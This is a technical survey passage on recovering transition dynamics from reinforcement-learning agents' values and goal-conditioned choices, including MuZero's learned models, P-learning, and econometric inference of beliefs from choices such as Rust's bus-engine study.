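In an environment with finitely many states, the number of surviving models depends on how often the choice of action affects value. With n states, a model has n unknowns for each action in each state: n − 1 transition probabilities and the reward. Starting from a deterministic policy that uses the action, we can make n − 1 variants by changing the policy's choice in one other state at a time. If each new choice is better or worse than the one it replaces, the original policy and its variants give n independent equations, which determine the unknowns. When this works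 for every action in every state, only the true model satisfies proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies.

Trained models may still vary a great deal, because they match the values only approximately. Grimm and colleagues trained 120 randomly initialised models on a 104-state version of Four Rooms. In one of the models trained to match the values of policies, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow. Some or all of this variation may come from small errors in the values.

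### What MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues also connect proper value equivalence to MuZero. They prove that the squared error in proper value equivalence, for the policy that generated the data, is at most a constant multiple of a simplified MuZero loss. Reducing the loss to zero would therefore make the model properly value equivalent for that policy. The simplified loss omits the error in the predicted policy and treats the search's value estimates as if they came straight from the network. The proof also assumes that the largest error in the values is at most a fixed multiple of the typical error in the states the agent visits.

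The result covers one policy, but the planning guarantee requires all deterministic policies. To narrow this gap, Grimm and colleagues stored past versions of MuZero's policy and value functions and also trained the model to predict those values. Across the 57 Atari games, final scores improved slightly overall (p = 0.044 in a game-by-game comparison of the two versions). The average score rose from 504 to 770 in Breakout but fell from 6,631 to 4,239 in Amidar. With three training runs per version, this is modest evidence that the extra policies help.

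### Tests of MuZero's learned model

Trained models do not reach zero loss. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents in Cart Pole, 30 in a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 in Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted over several steps with the total the environment gave.

For the agent's own policy, the models' predictions were almost exact over the shortest horizons, but the errors grew with the number of steps. He and colleagues tested predictions only up to the horizon used in training, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Even within this range, the models were not fully value equivalent for the policy that produced their data.

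MuZero's learned models were less accurate at evaluating policies that differed from the agent's own. Jinke He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole, and of 4 in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The models made larger errors in evaluating less likely sequences. The researchers also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because its model may not show that a better policy is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because 5 steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

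He and colleagues then tested planning itself. MuZero normally uses its value network to estimate what happens beyond the end of a search, but they replaced these estimates with random play inside the model. They also ran some searches without the predicted policy's recommendations. In these unguided searches, the learned model helped somewhat in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the recommendations, planning improved on the predicted policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true dynamics did. In Breakout, planning with the learned model never outperformed the predicted policy.

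The policy network's recommendations help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the model's prediction errors were smaller on action sequences explored with this guidance than on those explored without it. MuZero can therefore play well with a model that is unreliable for most of what the agent could do. The researchers speculate that the model may contribute mainly by enriching the representation of values and policies, rather than by simulating accurately. But their test was harsher than normal play because it removed the value network.

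MuZero's learned model seems to support long searches better in board games than in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move. When they then let it search for up to 10 seconds per move, it still matched AlphaZero's search with the true rules. In Atari, the benefit of further search levelled off at around 100 simulations.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, found a similar difference by training a decoder to turn hidden states back into observations. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for a few predicted steps but blurred by step 20. In three Atari games, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones for about five steps, the length used in training, and then deteriorated. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from the decoded current screen.

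An ordinary MuZero model may keep less visual detail than these results suggest, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the system. This encouraged the hidden states to keep details that MuZero's usual training doesn't require. The hidden state may also contain the ball's position even when the ball is missing from the decoded image, because the ball covers few pixels and adds little to the decoder's error. The decoder made little difference to playing strength. The average score in Breakout was 359 with it and 383 without it, and the average in Pong was about 20 either way. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning compensates for many of the model's errors, although very large searches can weaken play.

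### Is it still a model of the environment?

Under value equivalence, something that allows impossible diagonal moves, or in which nothing moves at all, can still count as a model of the environment, because it only has to be accurate for a stated set of predictions. A properly value-equivalent model correctly predicts how much reward each policy in the set will earn from the current state, but may be wrong about where the agent will be next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this a "task-relevant misspecification". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats MuZero's model as abstract, built to predict rewards, values and improved policies rather than to reconstruct observations.

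How convincing the reply is depends on the size of the set. If it contains only one policy, the motionless model of the ring qualifies, even though it is just a table of values rewritten as rewards. If its policies cover every action and its functions span all functions of the state, only the true kernel qualifies. Between these extremes, calling something "a model of the environment" is incomplete without saying which policies and functions it must be accurate for.

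For MuZero, the set is also hard to state. Its training data are weighted towards policies it has recently followed, and He et al. found errors even for its current policy. Its dynamics function also maps hidden states to hidden states, so we can't get the probability of moving from B to A without first working out which hidden states represent B and A.

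## Agents trained on several goals in one environment

In the three-state environment, the optimal Q-values for one reward did not determine where x leads from B, but adding the Q-values for a second reward can. Let p be the probability that x leads to A, and q the probability that it stays in B. In the original task, the average next value must be 2, so 4p + 2q = 2. Model 1 (p = 0, q = 1) and model 2 (p = 1/2, q = 0) both satisfy this.

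Now suppose the agent also learns the task in which A's reward is −2, which makes A worth −4. If model 1 is true, B is still worth 2 and x still has a Q-value of 2, so −4p + 2q = 2. Subtracting this from the original equation gives 8p = 0, so p = 0 and q = 1. If model 2 is true, B is worth 1.5 and x has a Q-value of 0, so −4p + 1.5q = −2. Together with the original equation, this gives p = 1/2 and q = 0.

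A second task doesn't always help. Doubling every reward doubles every value, which gives 8p + 4q = 4, and this is equivalent to the original equation. Lowering y's reward in B from 1.5 to 1 doesn't change V*. The new task has to change the relative sizes of the gaps between the states' values, preferably by a lot. Suppose the agent's original table has a small error, 2.01 instead of 2 for x in B. Combining it with an exact table for a reward of −2 in A gives p ≈ 0.001, but using a reward of 1.9 in A instead gives p ≈ 0.055, because that task is almost the same as the original.

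### One equation for each goal

Letcher and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of goals, where each goal is a reward function. As in column matching, the agent receives its reward on arrival, so under goal g, arriving in s' is worth

M(g,s') = r(s',g) + γV(s',g).

M is a matrix with one row for each goal and one column for each state. Let Q(s,a) be the list of Q-values for action a in state s, with one entry for each goal, and let P(s,a) be the kernel's row for that action. The Bellman equations for all the goals then become a single linear system:

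M P(s,a) = Q(s,a)

In the three-state environment, the reward comes with the action instead, so M would contain only the values, and the right-hand side would be (Q − r)/γ.

If M has rank n, where n is the number of states, the system has at most one solution. Rank n means no column of M is a weighted sum of the others, so any two different rows of probabilities give different Q-values for at least one goal. A matrix with fewer than n rows can't have rank n, so the observer needs about as many goals as states. The exact minimum is n − 1, because the probabilities must also sum to 1, which adds one equation. With 20 goals in a 68-state environment where any state may come next, each row of probabilities would still have 47 free dimensions.

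The main theorem for random environments is that n goals are nearly always enough. For any policy, M has rank n for almost every choice of n reward functions. The same holds if the agent follows the optimal policy for each goal.

The theorem also covers the common case of one goal per state, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. For these goals, M has rank n for all but finitely many discount factors. When γ is 0, M is the table of rewards, which has rank n. For a fixed policy, there is a determinant that is zero only when M loses rank, and it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. It isn't zero at γ = 0, so it can be zero at only finitely many values of γ. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the argument extends to optimal policies.

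Letcher and colleagues construct an exception with three states, 0, 1 and 2, and three actions, each leading directly to one of the states. The agent has a goal for each state but pursues two of the goals badly. When its goal is state 1, it stays in state 2 if it starts there, and when its goal is state 2, it stays in state 1 if it starts there. M loses rank at γ = 1/√2 (about 0.71), but the observer can still recover the kernel by requiring each row to sum to 1. The only changes to a row that M leaves undetermined are proportional to (√2, −1, −1), and these would alter the row's sum.

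**Approximate Q-values.** Suppose the Q-values for each state and action are off by at most ε in total over all goals. If M has rank n, the errors in the estimated probabilities of a row add up to at most

‖M⁺‖ (1 + γm) ε,

where m is the number of actions and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, the matrix that gives the best-fitting solution to the system. Its size, ‖M⁺‖, is large when some goals are nearly redundant, as with the reward of 1.9 in A. No method can guarantee a total error below (1 + γ)ε/2.

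The bound is much tighter if the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal and has one goal per state. The entries of M are then the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted, and M always has rank n. When ε is below 1/2, the total error is at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε), which is about 0.04 for ε = 0.01. Some agents learn values in this form by following one policy for a single task while estimating how well it would reach every state.

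### When only a few states can come next

In most environments, an action can lead to several possible states, but not to every state. A robot that slips may land in any of several nearby positions, but not on the other side of the building. Letcher and colleagues prove that such limits reduce the number of goals an observer needs. The table gives the number that suffices for almost every choice of rewards, and includes an example with 68 states and at most 5 possible next states.

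| What the observer knows about each row | Goals that suffice | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| It has exactly one next state | 1 | 1 |
| It has at most N next states, and which ones they are | N − 1 | 4 |
| It has at most N next states, but not which ones | 2N − 1 | 9 |
| Any state may come next | n − 1 | 67 |

If the observer knows the possible next states, each row has at most N − 1 free probabilities, and each goal supplies one equation. If the observer doesn't know them, roughly twice as many goals are needed. Two different rows that both fit the Q-values can differ in up to 2N entries, because each row can have N nonzero entries. Ruling out every such difference takes 2N equations. One comes from the probabilities summing to 1, and the goals must supply the other 2N − 1.

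### Why other policies and discount factors can't replace goals

Some learning systems estimate values for many policies or discount factors at once. Letcher and colleagues prove that this can't generally make up for having only one reward. In their example, three of four states are absorbing, so an agent that enters one stays there. An observer who knows the reward and the Q-values of every policy under every discount factor still can't identify the transition kernel.

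Suppose the absorbing states give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. From the remaining state, an action leads to each of them with probability 0.3 and leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.1. A second kernel replaces the three probabilities of 0.3 with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.9 under both kernels. An absorbing state with reward r is worth r/(1 − γ), so changing the discount factor multiplies all three values by the same number and the averages still agree. Changing the policy doesn't distinguish the kernels either, because the agent's choices no longer matter once it has entered an absorbing state.

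A random choice in B could distinguish models 1 and 2 of the three-state environment only because the models differed in whether x kept the agent in B. In the four-state example, both kernels give the same probability of staying.

A second goal would distinguish the kernels. If the only reward were 1 per step in the middle absorbing state, the average reward would be 0.3 under the original kernel and 0.5 under the changed one.

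### P-learning

Solving the linear system requires a matrix with a column for every state, which is impractical in large environments and impossible in continuous ones. For these environments, Letcher and colleagues designed P-learning, which starts with a guessed kernel and gradually adjusts it to fit the agent's Q-values. It needs no further experience from the environment.

At each step, P-learning picks a goal g, a state s and an action a. It draws a next state s' from the guessed kernel and an action a' from the agent's policy in s', then compares r(s',g) + γQ(s',a',g) with Q(s,a,g). If the first quantity is larger on average over the guessed next states, P-learning lowers the probability of next states that make it larger than Q(s,a,g) and raises the probability of those that make it smaller. This takes two independent draws of s', one to estimate the average mismatch and one to decide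 which probability to change. Both draws are easy to get because they come from the guessed kernel. In a real environment, a second draw would require putting the agent back in the same state.

When the kernel is a table, P-learning can use exact averages, and each update is

P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q).

Here P and Q stand for P(s,a) and Q(s,a), and Mᵀ is the transpose of M. If the step size α is small enough, the updates converge to

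P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀,

where P₀ is the starting guess and I is the identity matrix. The term M⁺Q is the part that the Q-values determine. The other term is the part of the starting guess that no goal can test. If M has rank n, M⁺M equals I, so this term disappears and the result doesn't depend on the guess.

Suppose model 1 is true and we apply P-learning to x in B, using both tasks and starting with a probability of 1/3 for each state. State C is worth 0 in both tasks, so its probability doesn't affect either Q-value. P-learning correctly changes the probabilities of A and B to 0 and 1 but leaves C's at 1/3. The result, (0, 1, 1/3), isn't a probability distribution, and Letcher and colleagues call it a "pseudo-world model". They suggest moving the estimate to the nearest valid distribution after every step, or using a neural network whose outputs always sum to 1. Either would give the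 correct row here.

A unique answer alone is not evidence that the agent has learned the dynamics. With exactly n goals, almost any table of Q-values, even random numbers, is fitted perfectly by one and only one kernel, although some of the kernel's entries may be negative. With more than n goals, random numbers would almost never have a perfect fit, so the extra goals provide a check. A more direct test is to compare the extracted kernel with the true one.

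### Models extracted from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues made that comparison in several environments. One goal was enough in the deterministic FourRooms grid. They recovered nearly perfect models with 4 goals in a windy version with local randomness, and with 20 goals in a teleporting version with fully random transitions.

Four goals are enough in theory if each action can lead to at most five cells and those cells are known, or to at most two cells if they are unknown. But if an action can lead to any of the 68 cells, 20 goals are far fewer than the 67 in the table, so something besides the Q-values must have contributed, possibly the extractor's starting guess. If teleporting spreads the agent evenly over the grid and the extractor starts with equal probabilities, the guess already describes the teleporting. The goals are then needed mainly to determine where the action leads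 when the agent doesn't teleport.

The gap between theorem and experiment is larger in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Its state consists of two joint angles and two angular velocities, all continuous. The theorem for deterministic continuous environments requires infinitely many goals, covering every dimension of the state, when each goal gives a reward only near a target and ends the episode there. Letcher and colleagues used four goals, each of which rewarded the agent for bringing the arm's fingertip within 0.2 of a target. No reward depended directly on velocity.

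The extracted model was much more accurate than the Q-values it came from, with a normalised error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 0.57 for the Q-values. With the usual normalisation, always guessing the average gives an error of 1.

This is possible because P-learning compares the network's Q-value estimate before an action with the same network's estimates afterwards, not with the true Q-values, so errors that affect both may cancel. For example, in a task with a reward only at the goal, multiplying all values by 0.8 would leave the relation between one non-goal state and the next unchanged.

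Letcher et al. also computed policies entirely inside the model for three goals that the agent had never trained on: a fingertip position twice as far from the centre as any training target, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of angular velocities. The policies were close to optimal for all three.

Position goals reveal how velocities change because the values for these goals depend on velocity too. How soon the fingertip reaches a target depends on how fast the joints are already moving.

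In MountainCar, a weak car has to build up speed by rolling back and forth in a valley. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent with four position goals and another with four velocity goals. The model from the position agent had an error of 6.7 × 10⁻³ and again supported planning for new tasks, including reaching the top of the hill without exceeding a speed limit.

The error figure is less impressive than it looks, because the car moves at most 0.07 units per step on a track 1.8 units long. If the error is relative to the variance of the next state, as is usual, a model in which the car never moves would have a position error of about 6 × 10⁻³ for evenly spread states. The planning results are stronger evidence, because that model would be useless for planning.

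The models from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and co-authors conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But this also means that the two models share most of their errors. Independent errors would not match so closely, so these probably have a common source, such as the network architecture, the training method or the extractor.

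In Reacher and MountainCar, the extractor assumes that each action leads to a single next state, which removes most of the ambiguity in advance. Reacher's next state then has four unknown coordinates, and four goals give four equations. Such a system usually has isolated solutions rather than a continuous range of them, so an extractor that starts its search near the current state may find the right one.

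Smoothness probably helps as well. The theorems treat each row separately, but a neural network tends to predict similar movements from similar states, so when a row has several solutions, the neighbouring rows can lead the network to the right one. Assuming smoothness is reasonable for a mechanical arm but riskier in a maze, where a wall can separate two adjacent cells.

Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents with networks of different depths and widths while keeping all other settings fixed. The rank correlation between an agent's return on its training goals and the error of its extracted model was −0.98 (95% confidence interval −0.99 to −0.95). This suggests that the extractor doesn't supply the dynamics by itself, since better agents wouldn't then have better models. However, larger networks may also represent values in a form that is easier to invert. Running the same extractor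 on untrained agents and on exact Q-values would show more clearly how much the agent and the extractor each contribute.

### Asking an agent to choose between goals

Richens and colleagues recover the kernel without Q-values. Their agent takes a goal as input and tries to maximize the probability of achieving it, with no reward or discount factor. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually taking action a in state s and then being in state s' at the next step. It can also consist of several alternative sequences, where completing any one counts as success. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

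The theorem allows the agent to be imperfect, but for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. It also assumes that the environment is finite and unchanging, and that the agent can reach any state from any other, sees the full state and doesn't randomise.

To estimate the probability that action a in state s leads to s', the observer picks some other action b and gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. The agent can take a now, then try a in state s n more times and reach s' at most k times. Or it can take b now, then make the same n attempts and reach s' more than k times. The opening action only reveals which option the agent is pursuing. It doesn't change the odds in the later attempts, because the agent can always get back to s. The observer raises k from 0 until the agent's opening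 action switches from b to a, then estimates the probability as k/n.

The warehouse robot's attempts to drive forward succeed with probability 0.9. If n is 100 and k is 89, the robot has a 42% chance of succeeding at most 89 times and a 58% chance of succeeding more often, so an optimal robot picks b. When k is 90, the chances are 55% and 45%, so it picks a, and the estimate is 90/100 = 0.9. The observer only needs to see the robot's first action for each k tested. A binary search would find the switch from b to a after testing about seven values of k.

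We would learn nearly as much from a much worse robot. Even with a δ of 0.5, it can pick the less likely option only if that option is at least half as likely as the other. It must therefore switch when k is 89, 90 or 91, so the estimate is off by at most 0.01.

The general bound on the error is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (n(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. Richens and colleagues state it in terms of depth, and n attempts make a goal of depth 2n + 1. For the robot, with P = 0.9, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.032. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves it. For any δ below 1, the observer can therefore make the estimate as accurate as desired, provided that the agent maintains this success rate on sufficiently deep goals.

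If a transition always or never happens, the bound is zero even with a single attempt, because one of the options is impossible and an agent with δ below 1 can't choose it. Rare transitions are harder to detect. With 100 attempts, an optimal agent always prefers "at most 0 times" if the probability is below about 0.7%, so the estimate is 0. An agent can handle all these goals without having learned that such transitions ever happen.

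The proof uses only the n or so goals that concern a given transition, so an agent competent at those goals reveals that transition's probability even if it fails at everything else. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such probabilities, each with its own goals. By Letcher and colleagues' count, recovering the whole kernel with goals of depth 50 would require competence at 100,000 goals, whereas an observer with Q-values would need at most 19 goals.

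Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment of this size, in which each action had at most five possible next states. They used a simplified procedure in which the agent chooses between a run of arrivals in s' and a run of misses. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000 steps. For the agents trained on 10,000 steps, increasing the depth to 600 only reduced the error to 0.031.

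The remaining error is about what one would expect from the agents' limited experience, and asking them more questions can't recover what they never learned. With 10,000 steps and 100 state-action pairs, an agent tries each pair about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts typically gives an error of about 0.03.

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked well on average. However, the agents were model-based, meaning that they estimated a kernel from their experience and used it to choose actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent would acquire one. Richens and colleagues also note that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the procedure recovers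 that model even if it doesn't match the environment.

### Myopic agents and agents with one task

Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent's choices do not constrain any individual transition probability. Such an agent is optimal for goals that it must achieve at the next step, but may be bad at longer ones. For each set of target states, it picks the action most likely to lead there immediately. If all actions in a state have the same transition probabilities, every choice is equally good. The agent's policy is then optimal whatever those probabilities are, so any single one could be anything from 0 to 1.

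The agent's choices still rule out some kernels. If it chooses x over y when its target is A, then x must be at least as likely as y to lead to A. The observer learns how the actions rank, but not the probability of any outcome. Longer goals provide this information because they let the observer compare the number of arrivals with a chosen number, k.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent trained for a single task, such as a chess program that plays superbly but can only try to win. Its policy doesn't take a goal as input, so the observer can't offer it the choices that the procedure needs. Even if someone gave it other goals, we would have no reason to expect it to achieve them, and the theorem guarantees nothing when δ = 1.

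The theorem also doesn't apply to the three-state environment, regardless of what the agent can do, because under model 2, x takes the agent from B to A or C, and it can never return to B to try again.

### Agents that randomise or see only part of the state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2. The observer now looks for the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to open with a than with b. With n attempts, the error is at most

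√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For the robot with 100 attempts and a δ of 0.1, this is about 0.054, compared with 0.032 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

δ has to be below 1/2 because an agent can meet the standard for δ = 1/2 on these goals by flipping a coin. Exactly one of the two options describes what will happen over the n attempts, so an agent that picks one at random and then makes the attempts properly succeeds half the time. This is enough because the best possible chance of success is never more than 1. But the agent's behavior doesn't depend on the transition probability, so its choices can't be used to estimate that probability.

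Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must handle. In the original procedure with 100 attempts, the two options together cover all 2^100 possible orders of arrivals and misses. Cifuentes needs only goals that offer two sequences each, and the error still falls in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is now the depth. A further extension covers partially observed environments, which Richens and colleagues had left open because it was unclear what an agent would have to learn about the parts of the state it can't see.

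## Inferring people's beliefs about dynamics from their choices

People act on their beliefs about the dynamics, which may be wrong. A driver who has never driven on black ice brakes as if the tyres will grip, which is sensible given that belief. An observer has to infer the belief from the driver's choices, because a record of what the car does doesn't reveal it. Those choices also depend on what the driver wants.

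### Choices among bets

Decision theorists met this problem in a simpler setting. Suppose a person is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 in state 1 and a bet that pays $100 in state 2, where exactly one of the states will occur. One explanation is that the person gives each state a probability of 1/2 and gets a utility of 1 from $100 in either. Another is that the person gives the states probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and gets a utility of 3/4 from $100 in state 1 and 3/2 in state 2. Both explanations give each bet an expected utility of 1/2. If the second explanation also multiplies the utility of every other prize by 3/4 in state 1 and 3/2 in state 2, no choice among bets can distinguish the two, because only the product of probability and utility affects the choice.

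In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage nevertheless derived unique probabilities from a person's preferences. His axioms require the person to rank prizes the same way in every state. He then represents the preferences with a utility that does not depend on the state, which selects the first explanation.

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind objected in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983) that a person can rank outcomes the same way in every state without having the same utility for them in every state. Someone who fits the second explanation also prefers more money to less in both states, and so can satisfy Savage's axioms, but Savage's method would assign this person probabilities of 1/2. Their remedy was to add hypothetical preferences, meaning the choices a person would make if the states had stated probabilities. If both states had a probability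 of 1/2, someone who fits the first explanation would still be indifferent, while someone who fits the second would prefer the bet on state 2.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that Savage's probabilities also depend on which prizes we treat as having constant value. In their example, the states are exchange rates. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in state 1 and 200 yen in state 2, and a person is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 in state 1 and a bet that pays $100 in state 2. If dollars have constant value, this indifference implies that each state has probability 1/2. If yen have constant value, the second bet pays twice as much as the first, so the probabilities must be 2/3 and 1/3. The person's choices are the same in both cases, so Savage's probabilities are unique only after we choose which currency has constant value.

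In an MDP, the next states correspond to Savage's states, and their values to his utilities. When the reward is unknown, an observer can make any believed kernel fit the choices by adjusting the reward, as in the three-state environment. Knowing the reward helps but doesn't directly give the observer the values, which also depend on the person's beliefs about everything that happens later.

### What randomised choice reveals

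People don't always make the same choice in the same situation, and the frequencies carry information. Suppose that a person randomises as Cao and colleagues assume, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where τ is the scale of the randomness (their λ). For any two actions a and b,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / τ.

If the person chooses a nine times as often as b, a is better by τ log 9, or about 2.2τ. Choices alone don't determine τ, because doubling τ and every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Economists usually set τ to 1, which means measuring utility in units of the noise.

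Economists also interpret the randomness differently. In their models, the person's choices look random only because they depend on circumstances that the researcher can't see, such as whether a mechanic is free that week. The same formula follows if these circumstances add an independent random amount to the utility of each action, drawn from a bell-like curve called the type-I extreme value distribution.

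The formula uses the person's own Q-values, calculated with the believed kernel. The difference between two of them combines a difference in immediate reward with a difference in believed consequences, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

The best-known study of this kind is John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). It examines the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. In Rust's model, the state is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine has a running cost that rises with mileage. Replacing it has a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero.

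Rust first estimated the transitions from odometer readings. In a typical month, a bus stayed in the same mileage step with probability 0.35, moved up one step with probability 0.64 and moved up two with probability 0.01. He then assumed that Zurcher believed these probabilities, set the monthly discount factor to 0.9999, and looked for the costs that made Zurcher's decisions most probable. For every set of costs he tried, he had to solve the replacement problem again.

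Economists call this assumption "rational expectations". It is plausible for mileage, since Zurcher had watched many buses for years. But his choices can't confirm it, as a smaller version of the problem shows.

Suppose that an engine is either good or worn. A good engine costs nothing to run, and the manager believes that it becomes worn with probability p each month. A worn engine costs 1 per month to keep and stays worn. Replacing it costs R and provides a good engine the following month. The discount factor is 0.9, τ is 1, and the manager replaces worn engines in 10% of months. The log-odds of replacement are then log(1/9), or about −2.2, so

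−2.2 = 1 − R + 0.9 (V(good) − V(worn)).

In the solved model, the difference in value is about 0.895 / (0.1 + 0.9p). If p is 0.1, the difference is 4.7 and R must be 7.4. If p is 0.3, the difference is 2.4 and R must be 5.4. A manager who expects new engines to wear out quickly has less reason to buy one, so a lower price explains the same behaviour. If p is 0.1 in the records but the manager believes it is 0.3, a researcher who assumes rational expectations will overestimate R by about 2.

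If the researcher knew R, the same equation would reveal p. This would require knowing R in units of τ, not just in dollars.

Rust's running cost depends partly on Zurcher's beliefs, because it includes the expected cost of breakdowns, which is the probability of a breakdown multiplied by how bad it would be. If Zurcher overestimated that probability, his choices would look the same as if he had estimated it correctly but disliked breakdowns more.

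### What economists must assume

Magnac and Thesmar show in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that inferring utilities from such data requires the researcher to specify the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen circumstances, the person's beliefs and the utility of one reference action in every state. The choice probabilities then determine the utilities of all the other actions.

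Cao and colleagues found that when the kernel is known, choices do not determine one number per state. Fixing the utility of the reference action supplies that number, but no equations remain for determining beliefs. Magnac and Thesmar also studied variables that affect the transitions but not the immediate utility. If two situations differ only in such a variable, any difference in behaviour must come from expectations about the future.

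*Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2021) shows that choices can identify beliefs as well as utilities under different assumptions. Its main method relies on people approaching a known final period, such as retirement.

Consider women who either work or stay at home each year, in households with low or high income. In the final year, their choices depend only on immediate utility because there is no future to plan for. Suppose that 50% of women with low household income and 88% of those with high household income work that year. If staying at home has a utility of 0, working must have a utility of 0 at low income and 2 at high income. The value of starting the final year is log(1 + exp(u)), where u is the utility of working. This value is 0.69 at low income and 2.13 at high income.

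Now suppose that 60% of women with low income work in the year before. The log-odds of working are 0.41 instead of 0, and the only new consideration is next year's income. If d is how much they believe working raises the chance of high income, and the discount factor is 0.95, then 0.41 = 0.95 × d × 1.43, so d is about 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

The inferred d depends on the assumed utility of staying at home, so state-dependent utility matters here too. If high income adds 1 to utility whether or not a woman works, choices in the final year don't change, but the difference in value between high and low income grows to 2.43. The same behaviour then implies a d of only 0.18.

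Data from more years can remove this dependence. If utility stays constant over time, it cancels when we subtract one year's log-odds from the next year's, so the remaining difference must come from having one fewer year left. If income has J possible levels, 2J consecutive years of data are normally enough to determine how the believed probabilities differ between actions and between states.

Their overall level remains unknown, because adding 5 percentage points to the believed chance of high income for every action and present income never changes the woman's choice. An and colleagues therefore assume that they already know the beliefs about one action in one state. If they know the beliefs about one action in every state, J + 1 years are enough.

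They also assume that the discount factor and the distribution of the unseen circumstances are known, and that neither utilities nor beliefs change over the years, which rules out learning. People may differ in their beliefs, but only if they fall into a known number of types.

When there is no final period, choice probabilities don't change from year to year, so the method needs a different source of variation. An and colleagues add a second state variable, such as a measure of the wider economy. People must have correct beliefs about how this variable changes, it must change independently of the first, and its effect on utility must be linear. A linear effect adds the same amount to the log-odds for each unit increase in the variable, so any curvature must come from expectations about the future. The researcher must also know people's beliefs about one action in every state and set that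 action's utility to 0.

In the 2018 working-paper version, An and colleagues applied the method to 1,767 American women aged 39 to 60, using survey records of employment and household income from before 1997. They split income into three brackets, divided at $17,000 and $150,000. To fix the overall level, they assumed that high-income households in which the wife worked had correct beliefs about their future income.

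The estimated beliefs were far from the actual transitions. For high-income households in which the wife didn't work, the believed chance of falling to the lowest income level within a year was 45%, while the actual chance was 0.7%. An and colleagues calculated that correct beliefs would raise a low-income 55-year-old woman's chance of working from 45.9% to 47.5%, but would make high-income women about 6% less likely to work.

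Households with more than $150,000 a year probably did not think they had an almost even chance of having less than $17,000 the next year. The estimate may partly reflect something other than beliefs. The method attributes changes in behaviour with age to the approach of retirement, so if health or family circumstances make work less attractive between 39 and 60, the resulting change in behaviour will distort the estimated beliefs. An and colleagues' simulations show that the method correctly recovers mistaken beliefs when all its assumptions hold, so they do not rule out this explanation.

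### Asking people what they believe

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking people for their probabilities. Wang's *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations* (2014) combines adult smokers' choices with their stated chances of survival. In judging their survival chances, the smokers gave less weight to their health and smoking than estimates from mortality data did, and more to factors such as age and their parents' longevity. A model using these stated beliefs implied that smokers cared more about their health and were more forward-looking than a model with rational expectations had suggested. The rational-expectations model assumed that smokers' beliefs were correct, so it treated their mistakes about the effects of smoking as indifference to those effects.

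Surveys can also support the assumptions that other methods need. An and colleagues cite a survey in which people's beliefs about survival matched actuarial figures at age 68, but not at every age. A researcher could then reasonably treat beliefs in one state as known.

Stated beliefs about the present environment do not show how people would respond to a new one. Bonhomme and Denis (2024) use repeated surveys of both decisions and beliefs to estimate how changing a person's circumstances affects their decisions, including through changed beliefs. They still have to assume that the rule connecting beliefs and circumstances to decisions stays the same.

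### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

In machine learning, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) tried to infer rewards and dynamics from the same demonstrations in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. They treat the reward, the real transition kernel and the kernel the demonstrator believes in as separate unknowns. The demonstrator's choices depend on the reward and the believed kernel, while the observed next states depend on the real one. Their method searches for the combination that makes the observed choices and next states most probable.

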